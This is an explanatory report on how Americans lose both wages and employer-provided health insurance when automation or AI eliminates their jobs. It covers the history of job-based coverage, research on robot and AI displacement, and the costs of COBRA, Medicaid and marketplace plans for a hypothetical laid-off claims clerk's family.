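# Losing a job to automation where health insurance comes from the employer

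## How Americans get health insurance, and what ties it to a job

In the United States, most people of working age get health insurance through their own job or a relative's. The employer chooses the plan, pays most of the cost and stops paying when the employment ends. Automation is the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence, for tasks that people used to do for pay. When it leads an employer to eliminate a job, the worker can lose income and medical coverage at the same time. Economists use "displacement" to mean the involuntary loss of an established job, whether through a layoff, a closure or the elimination of the position.

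When software replaces a claims clerk who is married with two children, the clerk's wage stops on the last day of work, and so does the employer's share of the premium, the regular price of the insurance plan. The whole family is on that plan, so they all lose coverage, either that day or, at many firms, at the end of the month. The employer's share for an average family plan was about $20,800 in 2026, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* by KFF, a nonprofit health policy organization. KFF interviewed 1,937 employers with ten or more workers and had a response rate of 11 percent.

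### Who pays, and who qualifies

Job-based insurance, which researchers call employer-sponsored insurance, is a health plan that an employer provides for its workers and usually their families. The employer and worker split the premium. In 2026 the average plan for a single worker cost $9,804 a year, of which the worker paid $1,672. The average family plan cost $28,303, of which the worker paid $7,471. Nearly nine in ten covered workers also have a deductible, a sum they must spend on care each year before the plan pays for most services. The average deductible for one person is $1,955.

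Most large firms in effect insure their own workers. KFF found that 71 percent of covered workers are in plans where the employer pays medical bills from its own funds instead of buying insurance. Someone who leaves such a firm has no separate policy to keep.

At firms with 10 to 199 workers, 29 percent of covered workers pay nothing toward their own coverage, compared with 5 percent at larger firms. But workers at the smaller firms pay more of the premium for family coverage, an average of 37 percent compared with 25 percent. Subtracting the worker's share from the family premium leaves an average employer contribution of about $21,750 a year at larger firms and about $17,600 at smaller ones, which a worker with family coverage loses in a layoff.

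Larger firms are much more likely to offer health insurance. Fifty-nine percent of firms with 10 to 24 workers offer it to at least some of their staff, compared with 87 percent of firms with 50 to 199 workers and over 99 percent of those with 1,000 or more. Under the 2010 Affordable Care Act (ACA), a firm with the equivalent of at least 50 full-time employees must offer adequate coverage to most people who work 30 hours a week or more, or face a penalty.

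The share of employers offering health insurance is lower in counts that include more of the smallest firms. *The Shifting Landscape of Employment-Based Health Benefits* (2026), from the Employee Benefit Research Institute, a workplace benefits research group, reports that 49 percent of employers offered coverage in 2024, compared with 67 percent in KFF's 2026 survey. Very small firms probably account for much of the gap. In 2025, KFF stopped surveying firms with three to nine workers, and including them would have lowered its 2024 rate from 65 percent to 54 percent.

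The decline in small employers offering health plans has so far had little effect on overall eligibility, because large employers employ about two-thirds of all workers. EBRI reports that the share of workers eligible for a plan has stayed between 75 and 81 percent since 1996. That could change if premiums rise faster than wages, as they did in 2026, when family premiums rose 5 percent and wages 3.7 percent. In EBRI's *Employment-Based Health Insurance Remains Leading Coverage Source for Working-Age Americans* (2026), Paul Fronstin, the institute's head of health benefits research, warned that this could lead more firms with fewer than 100 workers to drop their plans, while large employers might keep theirs and pass more of the cost to staff.

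Many workers at firms that offer health insurance are not covered by their employer's plan. In KFF's data, 92 percent of workers are at firms that offer a plan, and 80 percent of workers at those firms are eligible. The others are typically part-timers, temporary staff or new hires in a waiting period. Of the eligible workers, 74 percent sign up, and the rest may find the plan too expensive or have insurance elsewhere, for instance through a spouse. Together, these figures mean that about 55 percent of all workers have insurance from their own employer. Coverage is less common at firms with many low-paid workers. Among firms that offer a plan, 47 percent of workers are covered where at least 35 percent of the staff earn $38,000 a year or less, compared with 61 percent at other firms. At retail firms that offer a plan, 32 percent of workers are covered.

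Job-based insurance covers almost 157 million people under 65, including workers' spouses and children. That was 61 percent of the age group in 2024 by EBRI's count, down from around 70 percent between 1970 and 1989. About 70 million workers have coverage through their own employer, according to KFF, so each of those jobs insures an average of roughly one person besides the worker.

Coverage also rises with education. In a 2025 report, the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank, pooled six years of Census Bureau survey data on workers aged 18 to 64. The job-based column below includes workers on a relative's plan. Medicaid is the public program for people with low incomes.

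| Highest education | Job-based plan | Medicaid | No insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 37.0% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| High school | 60.9% | 15.2% | 15.7% |
| Some college | 70.4% | 11.2% | 9.4% |
| Four-year degree | 80.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Advanced degree | 86.7% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| All workers | 70.7% | 10.3% | 10.5% |

The risk of losing both wages and insurance therefore falls mainly on workers with at least a high school education, and laid-off workers with more education are more likely to lose both. A third of workers who did not finish high school have no insurance. These uninsured workers lose only their wages in a layoff, and in some states the drop in income may make them eligible for Medicaid.

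### How insurance came to run through employers

Until about 1930, most American health insurance policies were "sickness" insurance, which replaced income during an illness. A state commission in Illinois estimated in 1919 that wage earners who fell ill lost about four times as much in pay as they spent on treatment. Thomasson (2000), in *The Importance of Group Coverage*, dates the shift toward covering medical care to the late 1920s, when care was becoming more expensive and its cost harder to predict. In 1929 a group of Dallas teachers arranged to prepay Baylor University Hospital $6 a year for three weeks of hospital care, and other hospitals soon set up similar plans.

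Commercial insurers found that employers made good customers. People who expect to need care are the most eager to buy insurance, so an insurer that sells to individuals risks ending up with the sickest customers, a problem known as adverse selection. A workforce forms for reasons other than its members' health, which largely removes that risk. One contract for hundreds of people also costs less to administer than hundreds of contracts.

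The Second World War gave employers a strong reason to offer health insurance. President Roosevelt wanted to hold down inflation, and his *Executive Order Providing for the Stabilizing of the National Economy* (1942) barred wage increases unless the National War Labor Board approved them. The order counted bonuses, gifts, commissions and almost every other form of pay as wages, but it excluded "insurance and pension benefits in a reasonable amount". Firms that were short of workers and could not offer raises could offer health plans instead. The number of people in group plans had tripled by the end of the war, according to a history in the tax policy publication Tax Notes.

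Tax law then entrenched employer coverage. Under a 1943 ruling, workers owed no income tax on what their employer paid a commercial insurer for a group plan. Later rulings left the scope of the exemption unclear, and in 1953 the Internal Revenue Service took a stricter position. Congress responded in 1954 by writing a broad exemption into the tax code.

This tax exclusion still works in much the same way. A worker who pays 22 percent income tax and 7.65 percent payroll tax on the last dollar earned keeps about $700 of a $1,000 raise, whereas $1,000 from the employer toward the health plan buys $1,000 of coverage. The exclusion cost the Treasury $164 billion in fiscal 2014, more than any other tax break at the time. Many economists object to it partly because people in higher tax brackets save more. *The Tax Exclusion for Employer-Provided Health Insurance*, a Congressional Research Service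 report, also includes the counterargument that the larger saving may simply follow from treating medical losses properly under a progressive income tax.

Researchers disagree about how much of the system the tax code created. Thomasson compared national surveys of about 2,800 families in 1953 and 2,900 in 1958. Over those five years, the share of Americans with access to group coverage rose from 48 to 67 percent, and the share with any private insurance from 63 to 74 percent. Access grew particularly among employed people and union members, whom the 1954 law should have helped most, and this supports the tax explanation better than the overall rise alone would. But group enrollment had been climbing since 1939, before the wage controls and the tax rulings. The historian Jennifer Klein, whose work the Tax Notes history draws on, mainly credits the New Deal of the 1930s, which encouraged unions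 to seek economic security, including health benefits, for their members. The popular account of job-based insurance as a wartime accident is thus at best half right, because wage controls and tax law sped up a development that was already under way.

Later Congresses built public programs around employer plans instead of replacing them. In 1965 they created Medicare, for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, for some of the poor, so public money went largely to people whom employers did not insure. In 2010 the ACA extended help to people without an employer plan and put pressure on larger firms to keep offering one. Some observers predicted that employers would drop their plans once their workers had an alternative, but EBRI found job-based coverage resilient. A job is still the usual way for Americans under 65 to get insurance.

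### The routes outside the job

Someone who loses a job-based plan has several other ways to get insurance, and the most immediate is often a spouse's employer, if the spouse has a job with benefits. Among firms that provide health benefits, nearly all of those with 200 or more workers and 94 percent of smaller ones offer coverage to spouses.

The Consolidated Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1985 (COBRA) lets most laid-off workers keep their old employer's plan for up to 18 months. They must pay the whole premium, including the part the employer used to pay, plus a 2 percent fee. The federal law applies to employers with 20 or more workers.

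Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal rules. Income limits vary with household size. Expansion states have opened Medicaid to nearly all adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level, and the federal government pays most of the cost. In most other states, an adult without children or a disability does not qualify even with no income. CEPR found that 8.6 percent of workers in expansion states had no insurance, compared with 15.7 percent in other states. Medicaid does not explain the whole difference, because job-based coverage is also more common in expansion states.

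The ACA established the marketplaces, where people buy individual plans. Insurers there must accept applicants regardless of their health, and federal tax credits lower the premium for some buyers, depending on household income. Marketplace plans cover just under 5 percent of workers.

Unemployment insurance replaces part of the wages of eligible workers who lose a job through no fault of their own, with weekly payments for up to 26 weeks in most states. It does not cover medical care, but the payments count as income when officials decide who qualifies for Medicaid or marketplace tax credits.

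None of these routes begins automatically. In the weeks after the wages stop, the claims clerk has to find out which ones are open to the family, apply, and in some cases pay. How serious it is to lose the job-based plan depends on what each route costs and how many people end up without insurance.

The clerk may also miss the purpose, companionship and daily routine that the job provided. The claim at issue is that where pay and medical coverage both depend on a job, losing it to automation is first a problem of material security and only afterwards one of the meaning of work. Material security means reliable access to income, housing and medical care whether or not one has a job. If the claim is right, displacement should do more damage where insurance is hard to replace, and less in countries where medical care does not depend on having a job.

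## How many jobs automation has taken, and from whom

No official statistic records how many Americans lose their jobs to automation. In federal surveys, workers can report that a plant closed or that their position disappeared, but not that a machine took over the work. Researchers therefore estimate the number, either by comparing places and occupations where machines spread quickly with others where they did not, or by counting the layoffs that companies attribute to automation.

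### How a machine can cut jobs and add them

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks and buys software that can do 40 percent of their work. If the number of claims stays the same, 60 clerks can handle the rest and 40 jobs disappear. Economists call this the displacement effect.

But each claim now costs less to process. If the insurer lowers its prices and gains a third more customers, it needs 80 clerks. This productivity effect also reaches other businesses, because customers who pay less for insurance have more to spend elsewhere. The software also creates new work, such as checking its decisions and dealing with customers who dispute them. If the insurer hires ten people for that work, and other businesses hire ten more to meet the extra demand, total employment is back at 100.

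Twenty clerks have still lost their jobs. The new positions may be in another town or need other skills, and some may come without a health plan. The numbers here are invented, and the total depends on them. For instance, if lower prices bring in few new customers, most of the 40 jobs stay lost.

The national figures can hide displacement in the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 through 2025, up from 6.3 million from 2021 through 2023, according to the Fortune article *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count covers layoffs for every reason, and automation accounts for an unknown part of it. Yet the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, low by historical standards. Most displaced workers eventually find other work or leave the labor force, and the rate counts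 neither group as unemployed.

### What industrial robots did to employment

The most detailed evidence on automation and jobs concerns industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble in factories. Their number in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007. Comparing companies that bought robots with companies that did not would be a poor way to measure the effect on jobs, because firms may buy robots when business is booming or when they are already in trouble.

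In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared employment across 722 US commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where people both live and work. For each of 19 industries, they measured how fast robots were advancing, relying largely on data from European countries that had adopted robots earlier, so that local conditions in the United States could not affect the measure. They then calculated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries that had employed its people before the robots arrived. A zone full of car plants had high exposure, while a zone of hospitals and universities had very little. If robots eliminated jobs, employment should have fallen in the more exposed zones relative to the less exposed ones.

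Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a town of 100,000 people of working age, that means about 200 fewer people with jobs, and a worker on $50,000 earns about $210 a year less. The areas most exposed to robots did not have different employment and wage trends before 1990. The effect of robots was also distinct from the effects of imports from China and Mexico, offshoring, and other kinds of computer equipment.

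Later writing often quotes a total of 420,000 to 750,000 jobs lost in the 1990s and 2000s. A rough calculation supports the lower end. The robot boom added about one robot per thousand workers, and 0.2 percent of some 200 million people of working age is 400,000. In an earlier version from 2017, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated an effect of 0.18 to 0.34 points, or about 360,000 to 680,000 jobs by the same arithmetic. The upper end of the quoted range therefore requires a larger effect per robot than the published article found. The 400,000 is a net figure, after subtracting the jobs that robots helped to create, so the number of people who lost a job to a robot was probably higher.

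Estimating the national effect from local comparisons also requires an assumption. Comparing zones shows how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, but it does not capture benefits that spread to other zones, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to account for these benefits, so their national estimate depends on that model.

Studies in other countries have not always found a loss. *You have been terminated* (Akar, Casalone and Zagler, 2023) reviews several. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced factory employment but that new service jobs made up for it. Graetz and Michaels studied 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found no significant fall in total employment, though the share of low-skilled workers shrank. Dixon and Hong found that employment rose with robot adoption, while the number of middle managers fell. Results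 for individual firms can differ from results for regions, because a firm with robots may grow by taking business from rivals that then cut jobs. The German result is harder to explain this way. It suggests that, depending on the economy, the same machines can reduce a country's total employment or only shift jobs between sectors. Germany lost factory jobs mostly because factories hired fewer young people, while workers already there tended to stay with their employers.

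### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

No comparable count of places exists for artificial intelligence, because office software spreads through nearly every town at once. The most widely quoted number comes from company announcements. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That total is less than 3 percent of the 7.4 million displaced workers in the BLS survey, although the two periods overlap only in part.

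The total counts only layoffs that a company announces and attributes to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman used a model to estimate that the net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026. That is roughly twice the average pace of announced cuts, which fits the idea that much of the effect comes through jobs that employers never fill.

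The total may also include layoffs that AI did not cause. Investors tend to much prefer hearing that a company is replacing labor with software to hearing that its sales are falling. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers' interests, suspects some "AI-washing", in which a company presents ordinary cost-cutting as automation. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, has said that the money for a job may go to AI whether or not AI takes over the job itself. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. A worker laid off to pay for data centers has lost a job because of AI, but not to automation in the usual sense.

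The monthly figures from Challenger's firm suggest that company announcements are a poor gauge of how much work AI is doing. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October, the fewest of the year. AI systems did not become less capable over the summer, and more American workplaces were using them. A few large announcements and changes in what executives thought it useful to say can explain the drop better than changes in how much work software was doing. Through September, AI was the most common reason employers gave for cuts in 2026, but market and economic conditions have since overtaken it.

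Attributions do show which kinds of work managers believe they can hand to software, and Goldman's comparison of industries gives those beliefs some support. Industries that have adopted more AI have had weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment, and the bank sees job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, Goldman called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October the bank also saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

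AI has also created jobs, mostly in other trades. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from that number would not give a true balance, because it would compare an estimate of extra jobs with a count of announcements, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. Totals also don't show whether the people who lost jobs got the new ones. A graphic designer who loses a job in Chicago is unlikely to take one with an electrical contractor at a building site in Louisiana.

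### A labor market with few layoffs and little hiring

The national jobs report for November 2026 was weak, but the cause is in dispute. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, while forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the BLS lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a point because about 178,000 people left the labor force, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

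Economists read the report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it strong, arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and that companies have few people left to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described a "low hire, low fire" economy with little movement. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back, and none of these explanations depends on AI.

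Few people are laid off in a given month, but those who are must look for work when few jobs are open. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that workers who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find a new one than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than other displaced workers, and younger workers took about three weeks longer. Part of this may reflect the industries these workers came from, since technology companies were hiring little for other reasons. For a household that depended on the old employer's health plan, each extra week without a job is likely to mean another week of paying for insurance or going without it.

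Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman expects AI to eventually displace about one in eleven workers, and that Briggs found companies have tended to hold off on automation layoffs until downturns. If that pattern holds, the small number of AI layoffs in 2026 is weak evidence of how many a recession would bring, and many of the people affected would lose their jobs when other employers were also cutting staff.

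### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has already changed employment concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up the tasks in each occupation. They tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

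Exposure describes what the technology could do, and it does not translate directly into lost jobs. Estimates of exposure also depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In an older study that Akar and colleagues reviewed, Dengler and Matthes found that 47 percent of German employees worked in occupations that machines could take over. When they judged individual tasks instead of whole occupations, the share fell to 15 percent.

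Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employ 89, which is 19 percent fewer than that. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

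Other findings also suggest that AI is a cause. The declines are largest in occupations where, according to data on the use of Anthropic's model Claude, people mainly have AI do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, which counts against the theory that high rates explain it. It remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

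Other results weaken the case that AI is displacing young workers. Their employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It was 8 points when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, with a margin of error that included zero. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Some trends in the exposed and unexposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that estimates adjusted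 for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

Most of the gap comes from hiring. Departures from jobs, including both resignations and layoffs, fell among young workers, at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. On the whole, though, the 19 percent figure reflects young people who were never hired, and so never had the health plan that came with the job, rather than workers who were displaced.

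Federal law lets people stay on a parent's health plan until they turn 26, so many in the study's youngest group can remain insured without a job if a parent has a plan. That coverage ends at about the age when they would otherwise have settled into a first career. The rule doesn't help a clerk with two children whose own plan covers the family.

### Who had the robots, and who has AI

Robots mostly affected people who worked with their hands. The losses were concentrated in factory towns, and workers without college degrees suffered far more than graduates did. AI affects reading, writing and calculating work, and the exposed occupations are more likely to require a college degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that women are more exposed on average. The division by education is rough, because customer service is exposed to AI and employs many people without degrees. The study found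 a similar gap among young workers in jobs that do not require a degree.

The change matters for insurance because workers with more education are more likely to have coverage through work, according to the CEPR data. A laid-off office worker is therefore more likely, on average, to lose a health plan than a laid-off worker without a degree. These averages are a poor guide to the years when robots were replacing factory workers, because many factory jobs, especially unionized ones, came with good insurance. A car worker who lost such a job in 2000 may have lost as much coverage as an insurance clerk would now.

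In earlier waves of technological change, workers with degrees lost less of their earnings after displacement than those without, and they are more likely to have savings or an insured spouse. So AI may put more health plans at risk per layoff than factory automation did, but among people who can, on average, replace them more easily. Which effect is larger depends on what kind of work they find next.

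The economist Ioana Marinescu expects AI to push many people from intellectual work into physical jobs, because machines that do physical work in person remain too costly. She warns in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that such moves usually involve long unemployment and lower pay. They could also mean worse insurance, since most retail workers are not on their employer's plan. An office worker who takes a job in a shop may count as reemployed in official statistics but have no coverage from the new job.

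### Whether it matters that AI is the cause

In an online discussion in May 2026, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) argued that blaming AI for unemployment and inequality diverts attention from the main cause, employers' power over workers. In its view, technology largely determines how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gains. Its economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer described their alarm about AI as "pretty low" and called it one of many technological shocks. They recommended better social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions, and low unemployment.

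The robot studies partly support this argument. Germany also adopted robots, and its total employment held up, so the technology alone cannot explain the American losses. The argument is weaker as a forecast. Past technologies did not cause lasting mass unemployment, which is a reason to doubt predictions that AI will, but AI can do a much wider range of tasks than a welding robot, and its abilities are improving quickly.

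When a claims clerk is laid off, the employer stops paying toward the family's health plan whether software took over the work, the company moved it abroad, interest rates led to the cut, or executives used AI as an excuse. The institute's own proposals for stronger social insurance would help displaced workers whatever the reason for the layoff.

The cause of a layoff affects how long the trouble lasts. A company that lays people off in a slump may hire for the same jobs when sales recover, but a company that has automated the work has no reason to. Mei's early finding that people from AI-exposed jobs take longer to find new ones is consistent with this. The institute also distinguishes a lasting rise in unemployment from a period of churn, in which some occupations shrink while others grow, and from a shift that leaves people in worse jobs. The evidence up to late 2026 fits churn and reduced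 entry into some careers much better than mass unemployment, but an American family can lose its health plan in any of the three cases.

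## What happens to health insurance after a job loss

A family that loses a job-based plan has four main ways to replace it, each with its own deadline, price and rules on who qualifies.

| Option | Time to act | What the family pays | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse's plan | 30 days | The spouse's share of the premium | Families with a spouse whose employer covers spouses |
| COBRA | 60 days to choose, then 45 to pay | The whole premium plus 2 percent | Workers whose employer has 20 or more staff and still runs a plan |
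| Marketplace | 60 days | The premium, minus any tax credit | Most residents, with credits for incomes from 100 to 400 percent of the poverty level |
| Medicaid | No deadline | Little or nothing | Adults up to 138 percent of the poverty level in expansion states, far fewer elsewhere |

### The choices in order

A spouse's plan is usually the cheapest choice because the spouse's employer pays part of the premium. At KFF's 2026 averages, a spouse who switches from single to family coverage pays about $480 more a month. A family that loses other insurance has a right to join the plan outside its yearly enrollment period, but only for 30 days, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FAQs on COBRA Continuation Health Coverage for Workers*. A family that misses that deadline may have to wait for the next enrollment period.

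COBRA continues the old plan, with the same benefits and deductible. The worker has 60 days to choose it, counting from the end of coverage or from the official notice, whichever comes later. Coverage can then apply retroactively from the day the old coverage ended. A healthy worker who expects a new job soon can wait almost two months and sign up only if someone in the family falls ill, though the family must then pay the back premiums. The notice can take up to 44 days to arrive. By then, the 30 days for joining a spouse's plan may have run out.

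COBRA also depends on the employer still having a health plan, so a worker whose company shuts down completely may have no coverage to continue. Many states have similar laws that cover some employers too small for COBRA. Some employers pay for a few months of COBRA as part of a severance package. When those payments stop, the worker gets no new right to join a spouse's plan but may still be able to buy coverage through the marketplace.

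The marketplace tax credit depends on the household's income for the whole calendar year. For a family of four in 2026, the qualifying range is $32,150 to $128,600. The credit limits the family's premium for a mid-priced "benchmark" plan to a percentage of its income, up to 9.96 percent. People with an affordable offer from an employer, including a spouse's employer, cannot get it. A marketplace plan is a new policy, so a family that has already paid most of its deductible for the year generally starts again from zero.

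Medicaid eligibility depends on current monthly income instead. In an expansion state, a family of four qualifies in 2026 with income up to about $3,800 a month, and it can apply at any time. Medicaid can also pay medical bills from the three months before the application, which helps people who put off the paperwork until someone got sick. In other states, parents qualify only at much lower incomes. Children can usually get Medicaid or the related Children's Health Insurance Program at higher family incomes than their parents can.

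### What a family of four would pay

Suppose the claims clerk is 40, with a spouse of the same age and two young children. The clerk earned $70,000 a year and lost the job at the end of June. The spouse earns $52,000 at a small firm without a health plan. Unemployment insurance pays the clerk $480 a week ($2,080 a month), which is close to the national average.

Before the layoff, the family paid $623 a month, the average worker's share of a family plan in 2026. Under COBRA it would pay the full average premium of $28,303 a year plus 2 percent, or $2,406 a month, which is more than the clerk's entire unemployment benefit.

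Marketplace prices depend on age and location, so this example uses a benchmark plan price of $2,000 a month for the family, roughly the national average for two 40-year-olds and two children. The family's income for the year is $35,000 from the clerk's old job, $12,480 in unemployment benefits and $52,000 from the spouse, for a total of $99,480. The family pays 9.96 percent of that, or $826 a month, for the benchmark plan, and the tax credit covers the rest. If the plan cost $2,500, the family would still pay $826 because the credit would rise with the price.

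If the spouse earned $85,000 instead, the family's income would be $132,480. That is $3,880 above the limit, so the family would get no credit and pay the full $2,000.

| Coverage for the family | Monthly cost | Share of the clerk's unemployment benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Job-based plan before the layoff | $623 | 30% |
| COBRA | $2,406 | 116% |
| Marketplace without a tax credit | $2,000 | 96% |
| Marketplace with a tax credit | $826 | 40% |

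Many families would pay more than the average for COBRA. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*, notes that 12 percent of workers are at companies where family premiums exceed $36,000, which puts family COBRA coverage at over $3,060 a month. A single worker on an average plan would pay less than a family, but the increase is proportionally larger, from $139 to $833 a month.

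If the spouse in the example does not work, the family's monthly income is only the $2,080 benefit. That is well below the Medicaid limit in an expansion state, so all four people can enroll at once. In a non-expansion state, the children probably qualify but the parents probably don't. The parents can still buy a subsidized marketplace plan for the rest of the first year, because the wages from January to June put the family's annual income above the poverty level.

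### Who falls between the options

The parents' position can get worse in January, when the clerk's unemployment benefits have run out and the wages from the old job no longer count toward the new year's income. Suppose the spouse finds a part-time job paying $1,000 a month. In Texas or Florida, that is too much for the parents to get Medicaid. It is also too little for a tax credit, which starts at the poverty level, so they would have to earn more to get any help.

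Researchers call this the coverage gap. It exists because the ACA was written on the assumption that every state would expand Medicaid, but a 2012 Supreme Court decision let states refuse. The Harvard health economist Benjamin Sommers (2020) told Congress that more than 2 million adults were in the gap before the pandemic. It is probably smaller now because several states have since expanded Medicaid, though ten had still not done so in early 2025.

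Families with incomes just above 400 percent of the poverty level often had good job-based plans, but after a layoff they must pay full price for whichever plan they buy. That limit applies to income for the whole year, some of which they may have already spent. A worker who loses a well-paid job in October may be over the limit for the year even though the household is living on unemployment benefits.

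Many people who qualify for help do not sign up. Sommers estimated that before the pandemic, about 7.5 million uninsured people were eligible for Medicaid and another 7.5 million for subsidized marketplace plans. Some did not know they qualified, and others could not manage the paperwork or still found the plan too expensive.

Few unemployed people use COBRA. *The Impact of Job Displacement on Health Insurance Status* (Nishiyama, 2026) cites KFF figures showing that about 130,000 of 11.5 million unemployed adults under 65 had it in 2017, or about 1 percent. But many of the 11.5 million were not eligible. Larry Levitt of KFF pointed out in the health policy publication Tradeoffs that people who lose jobs in industries like food service or retail may never have had insurance from their employer. The share is certainly higher among people who were eligible, though the price gives most of them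 a strong reason to decline.

### How many people lose coverage

Three studies have measured how losing a job affected workers' health insurance after the ACA's main provisions took effect in 2014. Their estimates seem to conflict, ranging from no loss of coverage to a drop of 20 percentage points.

In *Job Loss and Health Insurance Coverage*, Schaller and Zerpa (2026) used repeated surveys of the same people and matched comparisons to estimate the effect of an involuntary job loss. Before 2014, losing a job reduced the chance of having insurance by about 16 percentage points, and the effect lasted more than a year. After 2014, the drop was about 10 points, and people regained coverage faster. The improvement was largest for middle-income workers, who had previously been the most exposed to losing coverage. Part of the improvement came from more workers already having public insurance before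 they lost their jobs, which made them less likely to become uninsured.

Nishiyama studied which kinds of insurance replaced employer coverage after a job loss, using monthly data from a Census Bureau survey for 2014 to 2016. The study identified 486 workers aged 26 to 59 who had lost a job they had held for at least a year. It compared them with workers who lost their jobs later, because people who never lose a job may differ in other ways. The share with insurance from their own employer was down 18 percentage points one month after the job ended, 20 points after three months, and 17 points after a year.

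These drops are smaller than one might expect, partly because not everyone had job-based insurance to begin with and many found work quickly. A month after the layoffs, the share of these workers with a job had fallen by 48 to 66 percentage points, depending on when they were laid off, so many were already employed again.

Medicaid enrollment rose by 4 percentage points in the first month and by about 8 points after a year. All of the increase came from states that had expanded Medicaid, where it reached 12.5 points after a year. In the other states, Nishiyama found no significant change, even though workers there lost about as much job-based coverage. Coverage through spouses' plans and directly purchased insurance, which includes marketplace plans, did not rise measurably in the sample as a whole.

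The study included only 486 workers, too few to reliably detect a modest increase in purchased insurance. The estimated gain after a year was 1.6 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include a gain of about 7 points. The sizes of the estimates also depend on how the analysis is set up. In another version of the paper, Nishiyama estimated a drop in job-based coverage of 15 to 18 points and a Medicaid gain of just over 7 points in expansion states. The difference between the two groups of states appears in both versions.

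Higher earners lost more job-based coverage, and for longer. Among workers whose household income had been at least four times the poverty level, the share with insurance through their own employer was still down 24 percentage points after a year, compared with 12 points for other workers. Medicaid did not replace any of this coverage because these households usually had too much income to qualify. The higher earners most resemble the office workers whose jobs are exposed to AI, so the average for all displaced workers may understate how many of those office workers lose a plan. The estimate of job-based coverage does not account for the savings or other insurance that some higher earners will have had.

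The third study's results are much more encouraging. According to Medical Xpress' *Affordable Care Act key to keeping people insured* (2020), Sumit Agarwal and Benjamin Sommers (2020) used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a government survey of households and their medical care, to compare 1,350 adults who lost jobs before 2014 with 1,103 who lost them in 2014 or later. In the earlier group, the share with any insurance fell from 66.3 to 61.7 percent between the first three and the last three months of the survey, but in the later group it did not fall. Medicaid coverage in the later group rose by 8.9 percentage points and marketplace coverage by 2.6, which nearly made up for the loss of job-based plans.

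The results probably differ mainly because the studies made different comparisons. Agarwal and Sommers compared job losers in two periods, while the other two studies compared job losers with other workers over the same months. Millions of Americans were getting insurance for the first time between 2014 and 2016, so a person who lost a job in those years might have gained coverage anyway. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that gain looks like protection against the effects of job loss.

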